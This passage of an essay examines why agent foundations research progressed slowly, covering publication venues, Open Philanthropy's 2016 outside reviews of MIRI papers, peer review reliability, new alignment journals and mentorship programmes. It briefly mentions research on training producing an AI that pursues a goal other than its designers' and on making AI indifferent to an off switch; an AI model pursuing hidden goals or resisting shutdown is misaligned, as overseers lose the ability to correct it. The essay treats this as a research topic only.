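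Forum readers are less useful for connecting a result to other fields, because few specialists in those fields read the forum. ILIAD (2025), the conference organisation for mathematical alignment research, reported that some academics think alignment researchers repeat existing work and ignore earlier literature. Its organisers saw substantial truth in many of the criticisms the two groups make of each other. A popular post also does little to persuade a hiring committee, which has no reason to trust the votes of anonymous readers.

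### Were there really no venues?

Soares's complaint that AI had no venue for papers that mainly reduced confusion seems to have come partly from experience. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) predicted that outside reviewers would respond to MIRI's papers much as earlier reviewers for IJCAI, a large AI conference, had. He expected most to call a paper well written and correct, but to be unsure whether the mathematics was hard and not quite understand what problem it was meant to solve.

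Yet venues in several neighbouring fields did publish agency research. In 2015 LORI, a logic conference, accepted a paper by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano on reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

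Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein then used reflective oracles to solve the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. When two players learn about each other by Bayesian reasoning, each needs to start by giving some probability to the strategy the other is really using. This is hard because each strategy depends on a model of the other player, who is just as complicated. The problem also concerns embedded agency, since AIXI can't model a world that contains another AIXI. UAI, a leading conference on reasoning under uncertainty, published the solution in 2016.

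Conferences and journals in logic and philosophy published other results. TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge, published a short version of the logical induction paper in 2017. In 2019 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Critch used it to show that two different programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without being exploitable. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most selective in its discipline, published a paper by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein defending functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its decision procedure computes.

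Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, refereed another paper on the same theory, by Yudkowsky and Soares, for a journal. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. Schwarz wrote in a 2018 blog post that good philosophy journals reject nearly everything, and that he thought the paper's presentation was much less clear and accurate than it could have been. He said it was not rejected because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

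So agency researchers could publish outside their own circle, especially when they had a theorem about a problem that others already recognised. Having an author who knew the field, as Levinstein did, also helped. Soares's complaint applies best to work that offers new concepts without using them to settle an old question. For example, Garrabrant released Cartesian frames and finite factored sets mainly as online posts and preprints. But nobody knows how much such work journals would have rejected, because MIRI often didn't submit it. Soares said in 2018 that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers.

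Since August 2026, authors have also been able to submit work to a free journal covering decision theory, formal epistemology and the philosophy of AI, according to LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026).

### What happened when outsiders reviewed MIRI's papers

The best evidence of what regular review might have done comes from a grant decision. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI but found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate. It asked MIRI to choose five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and to favour work by newer staff, which would help it judge what further recruits might contribute.

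Four of the five existed as papers or drafts:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about getting HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer, to reason about proofs in a system like itself.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, was about the best estimates a reasoner can make with limited computation.
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others, gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them.
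- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, was about forecasting a series of events when the answers may arrive after very long delays.

The fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. It also used four technical advisers of its own: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers and one or two outsiders read each of the four papers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

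Soares had made his forecasts before the reviews came in. This table compares his estimates for the outside reviewers with what happened:

| Paper | Forecast: bad / middling / good | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | One reviewer unexcited by the problem, the other not very impressed |
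| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | One found gaps in the proofs, the other thought it added very little |

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with *Proof-Producing Reflection* as the main exception. Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive, which suggests they blamed at least some of the slowness on the conditions of the work. The comparison excludes much of the work of MIRI's older staff, which wasn't in the selection.

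The advisers also generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They strongly agreed that solving them was especially unlikely to help if people developed transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

### What the reviewers caught

Soares wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone found the result of *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect, apart from typos. An outside reviewer later found several problems in its proofs and concluded that the paper had not established its results, though the proofs could probably be repaired with considerable effort.

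One problem involved a limit on the probability that a certain total would reach a threshold *M*. The limit holds if *M* is a fixed number, but the proof used a quantity that itself depended on chance. If *M* is whatever the total turns out to be, for example, the total always reaches it, so the probability is 1, however small the limit is supposed to be. The reviewer suggested first proving the claim for every fixed threshold.

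Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote clarifications, which MIRI added to the paper, and the theorem held. According to the institutional explanation, outside critics should catch this kind of mistake, and they did so in one of only a few papers they read. But the mistake did the field very little harm, because nobody had built a long line of work on a false theorem.

The reviewers also pointed to earlier research. One said the paper could have used an existing framework for learning with delayed feedback instead of new and unclear notation. Soares replied that the differences from standard work mattered for his purposes, but granted that the notation was more unusual than necessary because he and his colleagues "aren't natives to this subfield". An adviser couldn't tell whether the proof was complicated because the problem required it or because the authors didn't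 know the relevant literature well enough.

The same outside reviewer asked why the paper didn't use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with good records. Soares answered that the paper had already described a case where this method fails. A single coin toss settles a long run of answers, so a forecaster that always says "heads" can look excellent after one lucky toss, and the method will give it far too much weight.

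Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very interesting alone. *Inductive Coherence* gave a simple way to respect logic, and *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a simple way to learn from patterns, but the two methods seemed incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction. A referee reviewing either paper separately would have had trouble seeing this, so ordinary review might have undervalued the steps that led to the field's best-known result.

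Before the reviews, Yudkowsky had warned the funder that a reviewer might dismiss the most useful ideas as obvious after reading them, because he expected those ideas to have simple cores. He also thought that complicated proofs were often a sign of confusion. His example was the off switch, where progress began when people stopped joking about the danger of holding one and recognised that making an AI indifferent to whether someone uses it was an open problem. Referees who reward difficult mathematics may well miss such progress. But if outsiders can't treat difficult proofs or their own reaction to simple ideas as evidence, they have little to judge the work by except the researchers' opinion of it.

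On the whole, the reviews fit the intrinsic explanation better than the institutional one. Reviewers found gaps in one paper's proofs and suggested related reading, but they mostly questioned whether the problems were important. Soares and the advisers mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to align AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI people built first. Checking the papers more carefully would not have settled either question.

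### The price of being hard to judge

The lack of a trusted outside opinion cost MIRI money. Open Philanthropy had considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. After the reviews, it gave $500,000 for one year, partly to acknowledge MIRI's early work on describing the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the evaluation. This was still the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI, 2016). But the larger sum would have made a difference, because MIRI couldn't afford to try out all its potential recruits that year.

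No outside reviewer assessed logical induction, a result that might have improved the verdict. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential while the reviews were being arranged, and only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, based on a presentation.

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It did so largely because a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. Before then, Open Philanthropy had found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. By 2017 it had also made more grants in AI safety and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

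Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. The review persuaded it only that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. Acceptance by a journal might not have had the same effect, since Open Philanthropy cared who the reviewer was. Earlier certification could plausibly have brought MIRI more researchers in 2016. It would have helped the field less after 2017, when MIRI had plenty of money and hired mostly for its other research programme.

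### How reliable is peer review?

Even large fields with many referees get inconsistent verdicts. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme of the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%, and more than half of the papers that one committee accepted were ones the other rejected. With a target acceptance rate of 22.5%, two committees drawing lots would have disagreed about

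2 × 0.225 × 0.775 ≈ 35%

of the time. The committees did better than chance, but not by a great deal. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23%, and about half the list of accepted papers would have changed under a second committee.

Those experiments tested decisions about which papers to accept, while Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested whether reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* could find mistakes. They inserted nine major errors into each of three papers. On average, the reviewers found about three of the nine errors in each paper, even after some had received training.

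Peer review in mathematics has also caught some serious errors and missed others. In 1993 Nicholas Katz was refereeing part of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when his questions exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year, and help from Richard Taylor, to get around it. Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem in 1991 that turned out to be false. Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky wasn't convinced the theorem was false until 2013. Katz had spent much of a summer on Wiles's manuscript, which few referees will do for an ordinary paper.

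Judgements of importance seem to be even less consistent than judgements of quality. Krummel (2026), in *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, tested a form of review for biology papers that scores the two separately. Across 162 reviews, reviewers agreed more about quality than about impact. Critics of agency research mostly question its importance. A good referee might catch a faulty lemma but is much less likely to settle whether logical uncertainty matters for AI safety.

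### Two experiments at ILIAD

ILIAD's organisers tried to build a better venue after their first conference, which had about 120 participants in 2024. They took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also found it hard to apply a consistent standard. They were pleased with the number and quality of submissions, which had been their main worry, but called the delay "silly" and set a target of two months or less for the next round.

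For the 2025 conference, called ODYSSEY, they offered reviewers $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a reviewer abstract, a public summary and assessment to print beside the authors' own abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at about $300 each, the cost was

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850 per paper.

The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond to authors after the conference. The organisers couldn't tell how much of the early speed was due to the money and how much to the conference deadline. They had not yet paid anyone or surveyed the participants when they described these results.

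Abram Demski's *Communication & Trust*, one of the accepted papers, shows what this kind of review can add to agency research. Demski studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. He asked under what conditions such an agent would keep its decision procedure, even if it could rewrite itself.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who wrote the reviewer abstract, thought Demski's most significant contribution might be a definition of a "fair" decision problem, one that penalises an agent only for its decisions. A problem that rewarded agents according to the programming language they were written in would be unfair, for example. Demski then proved that in certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. A second theorem gave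 conditions under which this trust is self-fulfilling.

Herrmann warned readers that the formalism was dense, that the theorems relied on strong assumptions, and that the proofs might seem anticlimactic. He described the contribution as conceptual clarification, and the paper was still accepted. So at least one venue is now open to the kind of work Soares said AI had no place for. Herrmann's comments are also more useful than a bare acceptance to readers who want to know which assumptions to check.

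His role also shows how small the field is. Herrmann had written a paper with Garrabrant and Josiah Lopez-Wild on Cartesian frames, one of the ideas behind Demski's approach. He was well qualified to assess Demski's mathematics, but he was not a distant outsider who might question the whole approach. Reviewers of other papers in the same volume did relate results to the wider literature. One called John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson's theorem about random neural networks a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results.

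### The Alignment Journal

The organisers' next experiment was the Alignment Journal, a permanent journal. Its eight senior editors include Kosoy and others from machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy. Its seven advisers include Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, Vincent Conitzer, and Aaronson, who once complained that alignment had neither experiments nor a rigorous theory to test its ideas against.

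The editors want work whose significance doesn't depend on a particular AI model or benchmark. A submission can offer a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". It has to be correct and improve the understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read at the time. The editors will also accept a good synthesis of existing ideas.

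They also invite negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the authors can explain. A journal like this could have published a detailed account of what went wrong in a failed research programme, which outsiders wanted from MIRI and didn't get. But it would probably reject the vaguer early ideas that Soares compared to Faraday's notes. Its editors turn away essays about research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

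Before the launch, the editors proposed paying a reviewer $100 plus $20 for each page, and doubling this for an excellent report. A reviewer would get another $100 for every week before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary report delivered a week early would earn

$100 + 20 × $20 + $100 = $600.

An excellent report delivered two weeks early, by the person who also writes the abstract, would earn

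2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500.

The page count leaves out appendices, where mathematicians often put their longest proofs, so a reviewer who spends a week checking a difficult appendix might earn no more than one who skips it, unless the editor notices and calls the report excellent. The editors said they might adjust the page count for long appendices and expected to revise or even scrap the scheme if it had bad effects.

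### Objections to a new journal

The editors share the common worry that journals delay research, and describe traditional journals as slow, expensive and conservative. They pay for speed and require authors to post a preprint before submitting. Other researchers can therefore read and use a result during review, so slow review should delay certification more than it delays progress.

The editors think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. They estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so review would add 1.5% to 6%. Paying reviewers might lead them to argue about whether their reports were excellent, or to feel that editors reward the wrong conclusions. Some government employees and foreign students also can't accept the money. The editors offer to donate it to a charity of the reviewer's choice,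 though they admit this is a much weaker incentive.

Conservatism is harder to prevent. Authors won't know who the reviewers are during review, and the editors concede that a reviewer could unfairly block a good paper without readers learning who did it. Their tentative remedy is to let authors publish the discussion if their paper is rejected. Authors can also withdraw an accepted paper if they can't agree with the reviewers on the public abstract. Neither would help much against a widely shared prejudice. If most reviewers doubt that agency is a useful concept, publishing their discussion won't get the paper accepted.

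The most serious difficulty for agency research is that few people are suited to review it. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even one outsider with the right background for *Proof-Producing Reflection*. ILIAD expected about 25 submissions for its 2025 round. At 2.5 reviews per submission and three days per review, reviewing them would take about 190 working days, most of a year's work for one researcher. A field of several dozen people could manage that, but the few who understand the hardest papers would have to do much of the work.

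The Alignment Journal's editors hope to bring in reviewers from neighbouring fields. They list submissions publicly so that anyone can volunteer, and they are testing AI tools that suggest candidates. They also expect reviewers to use AI, and point to a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which provided one AI review for each of 22,977 submissions for less than $1 per paper. Participants rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and one of the biggest advantages was in finding technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said that one had changed their evaluation.

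If this pattern holds, AI could soon do much of the error-checking that agency researchers used to lack, without taking time from the few human experts. It would help less with the doubts that dominated the 2016 reviews, for which the field still needs critics who understand both the mathematics and the systems it is supposed to describe.

*The Alignment Journal* opened to all authors on 22 October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced there. Its homepage then listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total, and the editors had found three. One paper was directly about agency. It extended a theorem that any sufficiently capable and general agent must contain a model of its world, which an observer can partly reconstruct by questioning the agent. The new version also covers agents that act partly at random and can't see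 everything around them.

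## Did a shortage of mentors slow the work?

The people best able to review papers on agency are also best able to train newcomers, and the field has very few of them. A shortage of mentors could slow research by keeping out people who would have done good work, and by leaving those who get in to spend months on questions an experienced researcher would have told them to drop.

### What an apprentice has to learn

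Most of the mathematics is available in writing. Garrabrant published exercises on fixed points to introduce people to the field's main tools, and Iliad (2026) released the lecture notes and problem sheets from its month-long course. Choosing a question and working out how to state it are much harder to learn from a paper, because the authors did both before they started writing.

A good example is the tiling problem, which is about when an agent should trust a successor as powerful as itself. Before proving anything, a researcher has to decide what trust means. Löb's theorem is an obstacle if trust means having a proof that the successor's reasoning is sound, but more is possible if it means something like expecting the successor to be right on average. In 2018 Sam Eisenstat solved a version of the problem for agents that use logical induction, which MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called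 perhaps its most significant public result of the year on robust delegation. A newcomer who knew all the relevant theorems could still have spent a year on proofs without thinking of switching to probabilities.

MATS, the programme that pairs junior alignment researchers with senior ones, calls this kind of judgement "taste". *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) says it includes knowing which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and when to give up. Demski, who mentors MATS trainees in agent foundations, describes a candidate's fit in MATS's *Abram Demski* as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Someone with 5 out of 10 for each skill would score 25, while someone with 10 for one and 1 for the other would score 10. He would still consider a brilliant mathematician with no philosophy, but thinks such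 a person might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful.

MIRI used to look for people who already had this judgement. In the 2018 strategy update, Soares wrote that the institute had required an "extremely close fit" with its research taste, and had known how to speed up its work only with an atypical kind of mathematician. He also thought that naming a problem precisely was "half the battle". MIRI could not teach that half, so it mostly had to wait for the right people to turn up instead of hiring able mathematicians and training them.

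### Whom MIRI trained and hired

MIRI came close to its goal of hiring ten research staff in 2018 and 2019. This is weak evidence that it had solved its training problem, because most of the new staff it named were programmers. Soares thought the software-heavy programme begun in 2017 gave researchers clearer signs of where to go next than agent foundations did, so MIRI could be less strict about taste when hiring for it. MIRI was still hiring for agent foundations "at a much slower pace" (MIRI 2018).

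By 2018 MIRI had plenty of money and many interested people. MIRI (2018) reported that more than 170 people applied for the 30 places on that year's summer fellows programme, up from 50 applicants for 20 places the year before. The programme was more mathematical than in 2017 and ended with many online write-ups. But it lasted only two and a half weeks, so it could help identify promising people but was far too short to train them.

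MIRI's internships were closer to an apprenticeship. Six people came for ten weeks that summer and worked largely on tiling agents. In all of 2018, MIRI had nine interns, including some engineers, and spent about $170,000 more on internships than it had planned. It was interested in hiring three of them and had made offers to two by the following spring. It also ran eight workshops for computer scientists. One participant joined full-time, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year.

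Two of the interns went on to do important work. Evan Hubinger wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Garrabrant and three people from outside MIRI. It explains how training might produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. Garrabrant considered it about as important as *Embedded Agency* for explaining the main difficulties of alignment. MIRI hired Hubinger in 2019. Alex Appel wrote several technical posts in 2018 and later developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy.

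MIRI chose its interns from a strong pool, and both might have done well elsewhere. Still, their cases make it plausible that the field lost something by having so few places like MIRI. In 2018 MIRI lacked people with the right judgement for agent foundations work, and only a handful of its researchers could pass that judgement on. Neither money nor the number of applicants seems to have been the main limit on hiring.

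### The newer training programmes

Other organisations now train far more people than MIRI did. In summer 2023, MATS had 60 trainees and 15 mentors, including John Wentworth, and described mentors' time as its main bottleneck. Three years later it had 120 trainees and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026*. The ratio fell from four trainees per mentor to just over one, so the shortage has eased for alignment research in general. Probably little of the new capacity is for agent foundations. MATS's 2026 programme included a group of trainees mentored by Demski, but the announcement doesn't give the number of places in it.

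PIBBSS recruits people from fields that study complex systems. About 20 of them take its three-month summer fellowship, according to PIBBSS's *Connecting scientists*, and 73 alumni have gone on to positions in government, AI safety laboratories and universities. These figures cover all the subjects fellows can work on, including agent foundations.

AI Safety Camp participants work with a project leader for a few months. Altair led one project there before he started Dovetail, and one of the project's members later became a Dovetail fellow. Another camp participant, Einar Urdshals, worked there on agent foundations and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists Urdshals at a later fellowship with a project on transformers, the networks behind modern language models. One person's change of topic is weak evidence, but the intrinsic explanation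 predicts it.

Dovetail trains people only in agent foundations. It reports that its first fellowship, which began in late 2024, had 14 applicants, four fellows and one mentor. A later group had at least five fellows, who gave talks on their projects in early 2026. The next fellowship offered roughly four to six places under two leaders.

Iliad is larger but covers much more than agency. It accepted 16 of 40 applicants for its first month-long Intensive, in April 2026. One of the course's 20 one-day modules was on agent foundations. In about six and a half hours, students could get an introduction to coherence arguments, Löb's theorem, tiling agents, logical induction, two decision theories and the thermodynamics of optimisation, which is a good way to find out whether they like the subject. Iliad scheduled five more Intensives for 2026, so if each was the same size, about 100 people took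 the course that year.

Iliad also announced five groups of research fellows for 2026, each with mentors and lasting 11 to 14 weeks. It planned to choose participants for its autumn programmes by "estimated mathematical strength" and gave no separate test of philosophical judgement, so its criterion covered only half of Demski's formula.

| Programme | Places | Mentors | Length | What participants did next |
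|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI summer fellows, 2018 | 30 | Unknown | 2.5 weeks | Some kept working with MIRI staff or one another |
| MIRI interns, 2018 | 9 | Unknown | About 2.5 months | MIRI made offers to 2 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 in all subjects | 100 | 10–12 weeks, with a possible 6–12 more months | Unknown for agent foundations |
| PIBBSS | About 20 a year in all subjects | Unknown | 3 months | Unknown for agent foundations |
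| AI Safety Camp, Altair's project | Unknown | 1 | 3 months | 1 became a Dovetail fellow |
| Dovetail, first group | 4 | 1 | 3 months, then 4 more | Careers unknown |
| Dovetail, 2026 | 4–6 | 2 | 10 weeks | Unknown |
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | 16 | About 20 contributors to the course | 4 weeks | Unknown |
| Iliad fellowships, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 11–14 weeks | Too early, as the last ends in March 2027 |

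The last column matters most, but it is nearly empty. MATS has surveyed its former trainees, but its results don't separate agent foundations from other subjects. In one survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research. One respondent was on MIRI's agent foundations team, which has since closed. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* says they were mostly engaged and successful alumni. There seems to be no public count of how many agent foundations trainees were still in the field two years later.

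### How much supervision trainees get

By default, Demski offers each MATS trainee an hour alone with him every week, plus a two-hour group meeting. Over twelve weeks, this adds up to

12 × (1 + 2) = 36 hours,

and only 12 of those hours are one-to-one. A doctoral student who sees a supervisor for an hour a week, forty weeks a year, gets 200 hours over five years. MATS trainees can also apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and about 80% of recent applicants received one, so the most committed can get considerably more.

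Much of a short fellowship is spent catching up. Dovetail told applicants for its ten-week fellowship in 2026 that they would need about six weeks to learn enough to see how the field's concepts related to its research problems, which leaves about four weeks for research. The first fellowship nominally lasted three months, but its four fellows worked about 1,000 hours in total, an average of 250 hours or about six full-time weeks each, so they had barely caught up when the original term ended. Their mentor, Altair, thought the fellowship had gone well enough to extend by four months, and expected a much better chance of results by the end of the extension.

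Altair's report describes the limits of relying on one mentor. The four fellows each had a different project, and he couldn't keep up with the technical details of all of them, even those he had suggested. He thought he should have given the fellows related problems so that they could help one another. He also rejected some applicants because their mathematics was too advanced for him to help them. A shortage of senior mentors can therefore keep out the strongest candidates as well as weaker ones.

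Money was a limit too. Altair was impressed by his applicants and wished he had more funding to offer. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote that many of the people it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who could find nothing better. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS could not fund all the trainees its mentors wanted. But Rocket and colleagues also found that 95% of mentors would have made less progress on their own projects if they had taken one more trainee. When a field has only a few established researchers, the time they spend teaching reduces the time they have for research the field needs.

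The MIRI project that Thomas Kwa described shows that working with a senior researcher isn't always an apprenticeship. Soares gave the team only occasional attention, and a mentor who saw them every week would probably have steered them away from unpromising work sooner. After a year, Kwa thought his ideas were much better than before, but he couldn't tell how much of this he owed to Soares. He hoped his account would start a discussion of, among other things, how new researchers could "stop flailing around so much".

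Vivek Hebbar, who had set up the arrangement with Soares, was a MATS mentor in summer 2023. Doctoral students also teach undergraduates while still learning themselves, but a professor usually supervises both.

### A simple model of the pipeline

A small calculation shows how slowly a field grows when it has few mentors. Suppose it has five, each of whom takes two trainees a year. One trainee in ten stays in the field, and one mentor in ten leaves each year. The field then gains

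5 × 2 × 0.1 = 1 researcher a year

and loses

5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

for a net gain of half a researcher. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published the real ones.

The calculation is too optimistic because a newcomer can't mentor anyone straight away. If newcomers became mentors immediately, the number of mentors would grow from five to 13 in ten years. If each newcomer instead needs five years of experience, and nobody is already in training at the start, the number falls to about 3.3 after four years. The first newcomer is ready to mentor a year later, and after ten years there are still only about 5.5 mentors.

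Now suppose that three of the five work for the same organisation and all stop mentoring when it closes their team.

| Situation | Trainees a year | Stay | Mentors who leave | Net gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mentors | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three of the five stop mentoring | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Five mentors, one trainee in five stays | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Five mentors, one trainee in twenty stays | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

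With the same five-year delay, the number of mentors would rise from the remaining two to about 2.2 after ten years and return to five after roughly 25. A field this small could hardly recover from such a loss by training alone, so it would have to bring in experienced people from elsewhere.

The end of MIRI's team in 2024 was less damaging than this, because at least one member, Demski, kept teaching through work with MATS. The near-complete turnovers at MIRI around 2014 and 2017 may have been worse, since in a model like this a complete turnover leaves nobody to train the next group.

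In the model, raising the share of trainees who stay from one in ten to one in five triples the yearly gain, as would doubling the number of trainees. Keeping people depends more on jobs or grants than on mentors. In the MATS survey from the winter of 2023–24, trainees said that mentorship had become much less of an obstacle to their careers during the programme, while funding had become more of one. A mentor can spend months training someone who then leaves because they can't find funding. Over the years, a shortage of stable jobs may cause part of the apparent shortage of mentors.

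### What happens when students lose their professors

The best evidence on how much mentors matter in mathematics comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of about 18% of the mathematics professors at German universities in 1933 and 1934. They were dismissed because they were Jewish or because the regime considered them politically unreliable. Göttingen, then one of the world's leading centres of mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some other departments lost none.

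In *Quality Matters*, Fabian Waldinger (2010) compared doctoral students in the departments that had lost professors with students elsewhere, before and after the dismissals. Students hadn't caused the dismissals, so he could separate the effect of good professors from the tendency of good students to seek them out. He measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its members. An increase of one standard deviation, a large but ordinary difference between departments, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points.

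In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger used the same dismissals to study established scientists. He found no sign that physicists, chemists and mathematicians published less after losing good colleagues in their own department. So senior scientists seem to matter much more to students than to one another. If agent foundations is similar, the shortage of mentors did little harm to people like Garrabrant and Demski once they were established, and most of the damage was to newcomers who never became established researchers.

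*Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi, 2020), a broader study, traced nearly 40,000 scientists and compared the students of future prizewinners with students of otherwise similar mentors. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes or reach similar distinction. They did best when they moved to topics of their own and wrote few papers with their mentors. This fits the idea that a good mentor teaches people how to choose problems, although the study can't fully rule out that future prizewinners attracted better students in ways the data missed.

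German mathematicians had centuries of results to build on and broadly agreed about what counted as a good problem. Their students needed help finding such a problem and solving it. A newcomer to agent foundations can't rely on such agreement, so a mentor might be even more valuable or might have less to teach.

### Would more trainees have solved more problems?

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that more mentors would have helped much. If nobody knows how to state a question properly, adding newcomers may produce more versions of it but no answer. Dovetail itself tells applicants that "No one is an expert in agent foundations" and describes many of its ideas as "pre-mathematical", meaning that researchers must first find a suitable formal language for them.

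Dovetail's first fellowship gives some support to the intrinsic explanation, under which newcomers should get stuck where their mentors did. The fellows wrote four explanations of existing work, two posts with small original results, and two with ideas that were not yet formal. They wrote no papers, essentially because they had no results to put in them, Altair said. He had been a MIRI fellow and a MATS scholar, so he had more training than most people in the field, yet he reported no result of his own after three years. But Altair also blamed his own inexperience, and a few hundred hours per person is a very small test.

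MIRI's results in 2018 are weak evidence for the same conclusion. MIRI put a large share of its effort that year into recruitment and training. At the start of the year, Garrabrant had forecast how much progress MIRI would publish in each of five areas of agent foundations. He later judged that the published work met his forecast in two areas and fell short in three, partly because MIRI kept more of its research private than he had expected. One of the two areas that met the forecast was subsystem alignment, where most of the published progress was in the paper that Hubinger wrote as an intern.

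Even the introductory material is open to dispute. The summary of Iliad's course gives a standard argument about an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone could lead it through a circle of trades that each look acceptable but together leave it worse off. According to the summary, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it has consistent preferences that a utility function can represent. A reader objected, and another commenter agreed, that an agent may have no preference between some pairs of options. Such an agent can still avoid losses by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and its behavior may not fit any single utility function. If the basic arguments still need correcting, a larger course might mainly spread the mistakes faster, though it would also bring in more people who could spot them.

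Mentoring seems to have worked best where someone had already posed a fairly definite problem. Santiago Cifuentes, one of the later fellows at Dovetail, worked on extending the published theorem that general agents must contain a model of their world. His extension appears to be the result in the agency paper that The Alignment Journal had under review in October 2026. A few months were enough because the original theorem had already fixed the definitions and made clear what an extension would have to prove.

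More mentors could probably have produced more work of this kind, and years earlier. It is much less certain that they could have taught anyone to find the right definition of an agent, since they hadn't found it themselves.

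## What happened where conditions were different

Universities and company laboratories have the salaries, students and peer reviewers that agent foundations mostly lacked, and some of their researchers also study agency. If those conditions matter as much as the institutional explanation implies, these researchers should have made more progress on the same questions. Four lines of work are similar enough to MIRI's to allow a comparison, although MIRI staff contributed to two of them.

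### The grain of truth problem

The best test of the institutional explanations is the grain of truth problem, which economists posed before MIRI existed. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if Bayesian players in a repeated game initially give some probability to one another's actual strategies, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The problem is to find a large set of strategies for which this condition on initial beliefs holds.

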